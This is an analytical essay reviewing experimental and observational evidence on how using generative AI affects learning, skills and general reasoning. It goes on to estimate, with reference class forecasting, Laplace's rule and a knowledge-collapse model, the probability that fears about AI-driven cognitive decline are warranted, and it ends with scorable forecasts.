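ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by October 2026 *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) had pooled 14 randomised trials in which students used AI and then took a test without it. Nobody has a comparable set of trials for writing, television or GPS. But the trials whose length is reported lasted from a single session to eight weeks, so they are better evidence of how AI affects a lesson than of how it affects a person over ten years.

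*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found the largest loss of the 14 trials. Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics. Some could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 anything, some used a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some had no AI. All then took an exam without AI.

Students with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. On the exam, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. Contractor and Reyes convert the loss to 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 42nd percentile.

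Students solved more than twice as many practice problems with the tutor, but their exam scores showed no harm and no detectable gain. Practice scores earned with help are a poor guide to learning, as the Bjorks' work would predict.

The trial also made copying unusually easy. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) point out in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the researchers had loaded the practice questions into the chatbot beforehand, and that the exam took place in the same 90-minute session, so it could not show whether the loss lasted.

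### One model, opposite results

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a bigger loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant that could write the whole solution. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than today's. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

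People who used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The effect size is −0.74, which puts the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. But with 26 people in each group, an effect has to be larger than about 0.56 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this first estimate may well be too large, as with the word-colour test of the Google effect.

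The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from having to fix them. The AI group did not clearly save time, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

The experiment does not prove that AI makes people slower and dumber. Some readers assumed it did, and Goedecke addresses the question in *How does AI impact skill formation?* The AI group was no slower, and the quiz covered only a library that everyone had first used that day. Most of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and nobody tested whether they had lost any of their existing skills.

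Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with the same model and time limit, and got the opposite result. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. These students averaged about 63.5% on a test without AI straight afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, although a gap that large would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred. They also wrote somewhat better essays that week, again without AI.

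Some students broke the rules during the immediate test, and those who had been allowed AI did so more often. Excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the immediate gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and asked them to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. The students also had to stay for most of an hour regardless, so they gained little by finishing early. A teenager with homework due and friends waiting is in a situation more like the programmers'.

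The material differed too. People can learn what carbon capture is from an explanation, but they may have to make their own mistakes to learn to debug a program.

### Asking for answers and asking for help

In both experiments, people who used AI to understand the material did better than people who had it do the work. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as much as the group without AI. The four who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find their errors averaged 24%.

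Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's. A week later, without AI, that advantage was gone.

These comparisons involve very few people, who chose how to use the tool. Someone who asks for explanations may already be keener to learn. Trials that randomly assign how people use AI are more convincing, and Contractor and Reyes found six. Researchers steered learners, for example, with prompts that withheld answers or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six trials, the steered learners did better on a later test, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, steering made no clear difference.

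Written guidance led students of Esperanto to paste fewer questions into a chatbot, but it did not raise their exam scores. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback about people's own thinking also reduces how much they hand over to AI. If the Esperanto result is typical, that reduction will not necessarily help them learn more.

### Ten minutes of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in all, on how willing people are to keep trying once AI is gone. In one, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and a random half had an AI assistant that had been given the answers in advance. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on answering correctly.

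The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the assistant. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The comparison was therefore partly between a group that still included weak students and one that did not.

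Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people, screening them with a short test before giving anyone AI. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%. That difference is 0.20 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of one problem per person. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better experiment on fractions therefore provides evidence of a small loss of performance but little evidence of a loss of persistence.

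A third experiment, on reading comprehension, had clearer results with fewer people. After answering five questions with or without AI, 168 people answered three on their own. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the control group. Any answer that took less than five seconds counted as a skip.

Adults are unlikely to have become worse readers in ten minutes. Some of them probably stopped trying, which would support Liu and colleagues' account of persistence but would be a change in effort rather than ability. Annoyance at losing the AI is another possible cause. The researchers also gave the control groups a sidebar and took it away, so that the screen changed for everyone. In the reading experiment, however, that sidebar held only general tips, so losing it was not very similar to losing an AI that answers the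 questions.

In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and people who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. Since AI hadn't helped this last group, their high score suggests that more capable or more motivated people were more likely to ignore it. This makes it hard to attribute the low score of people who asked for answers entirely to how they used the assistant.

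Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or build up with daily use. They cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework later remembered less.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found similarly mixed results in a board game. Players with AI help finished a round with about 27 of 64 discs, while players without it had about 22. Once the help was removed, the players who had received it had no reliable advantage, but they rated their success higher than the other players rated theirs. People who search the internet overestimate their knowledge in much the same way.

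### Tutoring trials with gains

Across the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled, students who had used AI scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher on tests without it, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. That would move an average student to about the 58th percentile. Contractor and Reyes left out trials that tested students with AI still available. In Ellington's calculator studies, the result depended on whether students could use calculators during the test.

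The average hides a lot of disagreement, and the largest trials disagree as much as the small ones.

| Trial | Students | AI used for | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 1,423 | Half of weekly lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Turkey, mathematics | 839 | Practice problems | −0.19 with answers, −0.01 with hints |
| Nigeria, English | 759 | Guided practice sessions | +0.24 |
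| England, Esperanto | 572 | One session | +0.04, or −0.12 with written guidance |
| Germany, economics | 334 | Reading textbook excerpts | +0.34, or +0.13 after a delay |
| Germany, programming | 275 | One exercise | −0.01, or −0.07 with a tutor |
| Wuhan, dentistry | 187 | One week of skills training | +0.67 |

The eight-week trial in Sierra Leone is probably the most useful of these for a school. Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 classrooms to use the company's Gemini chatbot in half their mathematics lessons or to carry on as usual. The pupils used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, so the result does not show what would happen if they were free to ask for answers at home. In Nigeria, students who practised English with a chatbot also scored 0.21 higher on the school's ordinary exam, which was not designed around the programme.

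Some of the biggest gains come from small trials in medical and dental schools, and large results from small trials are somewhat suspect. Students' expectations are no more reliable. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 3.9 points.

All of these trials control how or when students use AI, and many also control study time. If students at home use AI mainly to finish sooner, they could learn less in total even if they learn more per minute. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

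### Months of ordinary homework

Strömberg and colleagues studied what students do when nobody tells them how to use generative AI. They followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county over 30 months, using records of homework and closed-book exams. About 80% of them had started using it by June 2025.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and university fell by 24% and 18% respectively, though the full loss took about two years to appear. If these results are right, trials lasting an hour or a week greatly underestimate the harm.

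The losses in exam performance were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who did their homework implausibly fast and got high marks for it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about as well in exams.

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each student's scores after they started using it with the change among students who never did. This accounts for permanent differences between students, but not for other changes that happen at the same time as a student starts using AI. A 15-year-old who loses interest in school in March may start copying homework from a chatbot that month, and their exam scores would fall with or without the chatbot. Students also reported their own starting dates in a June 2025 survey, although teachers had asked them to look up when they registered.

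The size of the loss, 1.4 standard deviations on the monthly exams, is another reason for caution. It is enough to take an average student to the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects makes the spread of scores unusually narrow, and that the loss is about half as large by the more usual measure, but even 0.7 would be very large. Teenagers in many countries use AI for schoolwork, yet between 2022 and 2025 average PISA scores fell by only about 0.14 standard deviations in reading and did not fall in science. Both results can be right, because PISA does not test last month's lessons, but a loss as large as the one in the Chinese study cannot be typical of teenagers' general skills.

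American data suggest the same thing and allow a better comparison. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), by Sina Rismanchian and researchers at McGraw Hill, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which they cannot easily outsource. By late 2025, high-school students were spending 31% less time on word problems than before ChatGPT, and college students 27% less, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. Time on graphing problems hardly changed.

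Students also did worse on word problems in supervised placement tests and better on them in unsupervised ones. They did not get worse at graphing. The pandemic, phones or weaker schooling should have affected both kinds of problem, so AI is the most likely explanation, though the researchers could not see whether students were using it.

The published figures disagree on whether the loss was modest, at about five percentage points, or serious, at about 20. FutureEd reports that students used to get about 80% of the word problems right under supervision and now get about 60%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that the *odds* of a correct answer fell by 25%, which would lower 80% only to 75%. The statistical adjustments might account for some of the gap, or FutureEd may have confused odds with percentages.

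The steady graphing scores are also evidence against the broader fear that using AI for homework damages mathematical reasoning in general. If it had, those scores should have fallen too. Instead, the students seem to have got worse at the kind of problem they had stopped practising.

Trials that follow people for weeks are still rare. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one study, by Rani and colleagues, in which people did better with AI, but their performance before using it did not improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group without AI, so boredom could explain the decline.

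### Workers and doctors

People at work have usually learned the job already, and the results for them are mixed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults diagnosed the cause of a problem, some with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did modestly better on these questions than those who had not. More educated people who had used AI did no worse than those who had not. The questions were about the task they had just finished, so the gain may come from remembering a good answer.

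Contractor and Reyes cite two studies of people in real occupations. Work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that customer-support agents learned from an AI assistant. In a study by Autor and colleagues, after using an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers did better when they worked without AI, but junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good.

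Other workers kept none of the gains they made with AI. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as performance reviews, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. They also cite research on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants were no worse off than before they had AI, so the tool was not competitive under this report's definition.

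The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill people already have comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors in Poland who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Their hospitals had introduced AI that helps to spot adenomas, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The confidence interval for that six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

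If the doctors really had become worse, about six more patients in every hundred would have gone home with an undetected adenoma. But the patients before and after were different people. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so even a small shift in the mix of patients could change the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the estimated drop did not shrink.

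Margondai and colleagues summarise the other objections that doctors have published. Only 19 endoscopists took part, and the paper did not report how long they spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths clearly fell, though one would expect a real loss of skill to reduce both. A separate randomised trial had found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear what the doctors would have come to depend on.

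Some evidence from the same field points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results reassuring. Deskilling among endoscopists is therefore a possibility worth testing properly. A hospital could randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and then have all the doctors work without it.

### Taught skills and reasoning in general

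Nearly all of these results concern something people had just been taught, or a skill they use for one job. The table sorts the main results by what people had to do without AI.

| Study | Test without AI | What it measures | Result with earlier AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Exam on practised mathematics | Taught skill | Worse with answers, same with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a new library | Taught skill | Worse |
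| Contractor and Reyes | Test and essay a week later | Taught knowledge | Probably better |
| Liu and colleagues | Fraction problems | School skill and effort | Slightly worse |
| Liu and colleagues | Reading comprehension | General ability or effort | Worse for a few minutes |
| Strömberg and colleagues | School and entrance exams | Taught knowledge | Much worse, cause uncertain |
| *Faster Completion, Less Learning* | Supervised word problems | Taught skill | Worse |
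| Budzyń and colleagues | Finding adenomas | Established skill | Possibly worse |

None of these researchers gave AI to a random half of a group for months and then tested everyone's reasoning on problems unrelated to what that half had used it for. Claims that AI weakens thinking in general rest on three weaker studies, all of which Margondai and colleagues discuss.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. Brain regions were less closely coordinated in people who had more help, and 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote the essay they had just written. But people remember little of a text they did not write themselves, and a brain that does less work during a task has not necessarily become less able to do it. In a published comment, Kohrs and colleagues also found problems in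 how the team had analysed and reported the data.

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the task. That may be sensible or careless, depending on how often the AI is right. The survey did not test how well anyone could think without AI.

Gerlich (2025) found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This is only a correlation, and as with the surveys of GPS use, it is unclear whether the heavier use or the weaker critical thinking came first.

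Some correlations run in the opposite direction. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology were less likely to develop cognitive impairment. This does not show that technology protects against impairment, because people whose minds are already failing may stop using computers. Most of the technology studied was also not generative AI.

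## Using past alarms to forecast AI's effects on reasoning

No trial has tested whether months of AI use weaken reasoning in general. For now, forecasters can estimate the probability by reasoning about AI itself, or by treating AI as one more case and asking how often similar fears came true.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that people rely too much on the details of a case and too little on how similar cases turned out. A publisher predicting a novel's sales may know about its author and plot, but she can also look up how novels of that type usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky advised starting with the average for the type and adjusting it only to the extent that her impressions have predicted sales in the past. If her impressions haven't predicted sales at all, her best guess for each novel is the average for its type.

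*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

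Flyvbjerg turned this way of thinking into reference class forecasting, a procedure for transport projects. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. Rail projects, for example, had cost an average of 45% more than forecast, so a planner can correct a budget without guessing what will go wrong.

### The answer depends on the class

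A new novel belongs to several classes at once, including the author's other books, books on the same topic and hardback novels in general, and a sales forecast may differ depending on which class is used. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, and he accepts that such a class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice of class as "both art and science".

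A rail planner with dozens of past projects can select which ones to compare with, but six past alarms are too few for that. For such short records, a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability that the next case will come true as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* of *n* past cases came true. The rule in effect adds one case that came true and one that didn't, so the estimate is never exactly 0 or 1.

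Five of the six narrow fears have some verdict, and three of those (calculators, television and GPS) count as warranted if we score generously to the critics. The rule then gives a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, that the next narrow fear will be warranted. This falls to 0.43 if the GPS fear was overblown, and to 0.29 if the television fear was too. If all three still count as warranted, but we also count writing's effect on memory as a real loss and the unresolved fear about print as false, then four of six fears were warranted and the probability is 0.63.

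Changing the reference class has a similar effect. Writing, calculators, search engines and GPS all take over a step that builds a skill, and the fears about two of the four count as warranted, which gives 0.50. Calculators and GPS are arguably more like AI because they work out an answer, and both fears about them count as warranted, which gives 0.75. People who compare AI with calculators and people who compare it with writing will therefore disagree before they look at any evidence about AI.

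### The argument from failed alarms

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, make the best-developed case that the past should reassure us. They point out that writing, the printing press, the telephone and the internet all caused much the same fear. They argue that we should consider any new prediction of decline less likely because a long series of confident ones proved false. They add that this record does not prove the alarm about AI false, because AI may differ in kind from earlier tools.

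The predictions were not all false. Critics of the calculator worried about schoolchildren's arithmetic, and arithmetic fluency did decline. Kallel and El Louadi's point that the calculator "did not destroy mathematicians" does not address that worry. Their argument works better for broad claims, none of which has proved warranted, but "proved false" is still too strong for fears that nobody has tested properly, such as Carr's worry about deep reading.

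Some predicted harms may also have been avoided because people acted on the warnings. Kallel and El Louadi credit "adaptive institutional and individual responses" for the good outcomes. Most of the calculator trials that found no harm took place in classes that still practised on paper, and schools kept paper exercises partly because parents and teachers were worried. If people dismiss the next alarm because past harms didn't occur, they may skip the precautions that helped prevent those harms.

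The alarms are not independent either. Critics borrowed from earlier critics, as Carr did from Plato, and most relied on the idea that unused abilities fade. The outcomes may also share causes. Schooling expanded for much of the century in which television and calculators spread, and could have hidden harm from both. If six failed alarms count as only two independent ones, Laplace's rule gives the next alarm a 0.25 probability of being correct, instead of 0.13.

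The familiar examples are also probably not a fair sample. Warnings that proved foolish make good anecdotes, while those that proved right tend to become ordinary advice, such as learning your times tables before using a calculator. Retelling can make warnings sound sillier too, as when Gessner's complaint about too many books became a claim about damage to the mind. Both effects make past alarms look less reliable than they were. But many false alarms must have been too dull to remember, so the share of alarms that were warranted could be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest.

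A related objection is that most technologies met little fear. Wall calendars, filing cabinets and spreadsheets all store information or carry out part of a mental task, yet they rarely appear in histories of panic. These cases don't change how often alarms come true, which is the relevant rate for AI because it has already caused alarm. They do suggest that critics ignore many harmless tools, which would make the alarm about AI better evidence of harm, but nobody has counted the technologies that caused little alarm.

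### An audit of alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) checks each of 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation. It classifies only four as real false alarms: the American responses to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* classifies about a third of the rest as real risks. Acid rain, for example, was on the list of supposed false alarms even though an American government programme had found that it damaged sensitive mountain forests. The evidence on another third was still unsettled, and Hansen and Tickner think people had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

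The finding of 4 false alarms in 88 cases doesn't show how often alarms in general are false, because the cases came from lists of alleged mistakes, not from a sample of all alarms. A case also could count as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it. Hansen and Tickner excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator had restricted the vaccine, but anyone studying alarms in general would count it.

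Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the team also counted many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. If so, the audit would have found few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that few were genuine false alarms.

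The swine flu case shows the risk of forecasting from a short record. When a new strain appeared at an army base in 1976, American health officials knew that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 also suggested that another was due in about 1977. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came. The officials had inferred danger from a run of past cases with no exceptions, and people who infer safety from a run of failed alarms are reasoning in the same way.

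### A starting probability for the broad fear

The forecast for general reasoning depends heavily on whether the alarms the audit classes as unsettled are counted as false. If all six broad fears count as false, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/8, or 0.13, that the next one will be warranted. But only three have much evidence against them: the fears about writing's effect on memory, calculators' effect on mathematical thinking and television's effect on reasoning. If only those three are counted, the probability rises to 0.20.

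New evidence then changes the starting probability. Suppose a result is three times as likely in a world where AI weakens reasoning as in one where it does not. A starting probability of 1/8 means odds of 1 to 7. The result triples those odds to 3 to 7, a probability of 0.30.

| How the broad fears count | Confirmed | Starting probability | After the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six false | 0 of 6 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
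| Only the three better-tested fears | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| All six, but Carr was right | 1 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The three better-tested fears, and Carr was right | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Changing a single verdict can therefore move the result almost as much as the new evidence does. The result also depends on the rule's built-in assumption, since adding half a case of each kind instead of a whole one, as statisticians often do, lowers the first starting probability to 0.07. The record supports the view that general harm is less likely than not, but it is not enough to distinguish a 7% probability from a 33% one.

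The correlation between heavy AI use and low critical-thinking scores is much weaker evidence than this. Suppose such a correlation would appear 90% of the time if AI is harmful and 70% of the time if it is not. Finding it would then raise the probability that AI is harmful from 0.13 to only about 0.16.

### Whether AI belongs with the earlier tools

Kallel and El Louadi think the best reason to treat AI differently from earlier tools is that it can replace the inferential step in thinking, whereas those tools mostly stored or transmitted the results. This overstates how new the change is, because calculators already carry out the reasoning in long division and GPS already chooses a route. But AI does this for far more tasks, including composing an argument.

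That breadth is the more serious difference. When pupils stopped doing long division by hand, they still had to reason in history essays and arguments with friends. A student who uses AI for essays, mathematics, programming and personal decisions has fewer chances to practise reasoning unaided. Many narrow losses could then add up to what looks like a broad one, even if AI never damages a basic ability such as working memory. In that case, the record on narrow losses, which is much less reassuring, would be a better guide than the record on broad ones.

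But people don't use AI for everything they could. They still follow conversations, judge whether an answer makes sense and decide what to ask. American students who got worse at word problems held steady on graphing problems, which were harder to give to a chatbot. Their graphing may get worse too, since a system that can read and operate a screen can also do those problems.

Krakauer argues that AI can take over even the choice of goal. Someone who asks a calculator for 17% of 340 has already decided what to work out, whereas someone who asks AI what to do about a failing business may let the answer determine what counts as success. In his model, this happens when the person is unsure of the goal and the tool is at least as good as the person at every part of the task. The shift is hard to reverse because the tool's model is too large for a person to learn. He derives this from his model's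 assumptions and has no measurements of people losing the ability to set goals. A person who follows good advice can also still reject the next piece.

AI also reaches many children before they have mastered the skills it can perform. But early exposure to television did not always harm children, nor did early use of calculators in England's Calculator-Aware project, where good teaching made the difference. Unlike a calculator, AI can do some of that teaching itself, by giving hints or explaining mistakes. On average, students in the short trials learned slightly more with AI. The differences between AI and earlier tools are good reasons to be less certain about its effects, but not all of them suggest it will do harm.

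### The knowledge-collapse model

A forecaster who thinks AI is too different from earlier tools can model it directly instead. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), AI gives people good advice but can still destroy the knowledge a society shares. The model concerns what a community knows rather than how well any one person can reason, so the closest earlier fear is Baillet's that learning as a whole would decline.

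In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and the patient's symptoms. People gain both kinds of knowledge by making an effort to learn, but they do so only to improve their own decisions. Anything they add to general knowledge also helps others, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and writes up the solution. When AI gives people advice about their own situations, they have less reason to learn, so they add less to general knowledge.

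General knowledge also goes out of date because the world changes. If *X* is the current stock, *e* is each person's effort, *L* is how much that effort adds to shared knowledge and *D* is how fast the world changes, the next generation's stock *X*′ satisfies:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *Le*) + *D*

Without effort, general knowledge (*X*) shrinks every generation. Effort also depends on *X*, because knowing your own situation is worth little if you don't understand the subject. A fall in *X* can therefore reduce effort, which reduces *X* further.

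Whether this spiral continues to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the return on a little more effort falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which halving the return cuts effort by 94%.

When little knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain the stock is roughly proportional to *X*², so halving the stock cuts the required effort to a quarter. The effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. The two exponents are equal when the elasticity is 4, which is why 4 is the threshold. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts people's effort to an eighth, which is too little to maintain it, and knowledge keeps declining. With an elasticity of 2, their effort only halves, and knowledge recovers.

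Above 4, a society can settle at either high knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. More accurate AI raises the amount of knowledge the society needs to avoid ending up with none, and beyond a certain accuracy the high-knowledge outcome disappears. Below 4, a society doesn't get stuck with no knowledge, but more accurate AI still lowers the level at which knowledge settles. In both cases, under some technical conditions, people are better off with moderately accurate AI than with very accurate AI. If accuracy could rise without limit, the benefits of knowledge would eventually vanish even below 4, but gradually.

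Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the remedy that follows from the model: a temporary moratorium on AI that gives individual advice, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. The cap would be hard to set safely. When elasticity is above 4 and a community shares knowledge extremely well, the best accuracy is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator would have to set the cap close to the collapse point without knowing exactly where that point is. Improving how people share knowledge is a safer remedy, because in the model it always helps.

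### Criticism of the model

Nobody has measured the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi regard this as the most important gap, and they expect the value to vary by field, because doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect. An elasticity above 4 seems very high for them. The Chinese students who started using AI cut their homework time by 30%, but we can't convert that into an elasticity without knowing how much AI reduced the return on an extra minute of work.

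The best evidence that the process has begun comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of that discussion may have moved to private chats, where its conclusions help fewer people, or to company wikis, where the knowledge survives but researchers can't count it.

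The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but AI already does in fields such as protein structure and mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues model a version of this in an extension, where AI-generated data keeps knowledge from reaching zero but does not necessarily stop it from falling. The outcome depends on whether AI adds more knowledge than people stop adding, which could differ between biology and household finance.

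In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same age and lives for one period. Real societies have older experts who pass on knowledge for the sake of apprentices and children, not to improve their own next decision. AI advice would not remove their reason to teach, and even a few such experts would stop knowledge from falling to zero.

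Robbins is right that the result of zero comes from leaving these people out. But a society could still settle at a low level of knowledge. Today's older experts learned their subjects before AI could do the work for them, and if young people now learn much less, there will be fewer experts to play that role in forty years. The objection is therefore stronger against predictions of a sudden collapse than against predictions of a slow decline.

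### Forecasts that someone could score

Unlike the 2010 survey about Google and intelligence, each forecast below gives a clear measure and a probability as well as a date. The probabilities are based on the past record, then adjusted using judgment about the evidence on AI.

| Forecast | Measure | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who can ask AI for answers learn less of the skill they practise | An average loss of at least 0.1 standard deviations on tests without AI, across at least five randomised trials that each last a term or more | End of 2030 | 0.65 |
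| AI weakens reasoning in general | A loss of at least 0.1 standard deviations on problems unrelated to people's AI use, in a randomised trial of at least 2,000 people over six months or more | End of 2030 | 0.10 |
| Teenagers' skills decline across the board | OECD averages in reading, mathematics and science each at least 10 points below 2025 | The 2029 round of PISA | 0.10 |
| AI advice gets worse as public knowledge thins out | The best model's accuracy on newly written programming questions of equal difficulty is lower than in 2026 | End of 2029 | 0.03 |

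The forecasts about trials lapse if nobody runs the trials. The forecast about learning starts from 0.57 and rises a little because of the losses among Turkish students and among programmers learning a new library. The increase is small because American undergraduates who could use AI freely, and whose main task was to learn, did better afterwards when working without it.

The forecast for general reasoning is lower than most of the starting probabilities in the earlier table because the trial lasts only six months. AI could do harm over twenty years that the trial would miss, so a null result should reduce the fear without ending it.

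The PISA forecast requires scores to fall in all three subjects, as they should if AI does general damage, though such a fall could have other causes. The forecast about AI advice tests the most distinctive prediction that Kallel and El Louadi draw from the knowledge-collapse model, which is that AI's recommendations will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This forecast has a very low probability, partly because AI is improving quickly and any such effect would probably take longer than three years to appear.

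A common way to score these forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.10 for general harm scores 0.01 if the trial finds none and 0.81 if it finds some. A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.36 if the trial finds none and 0.16 if it finds some.
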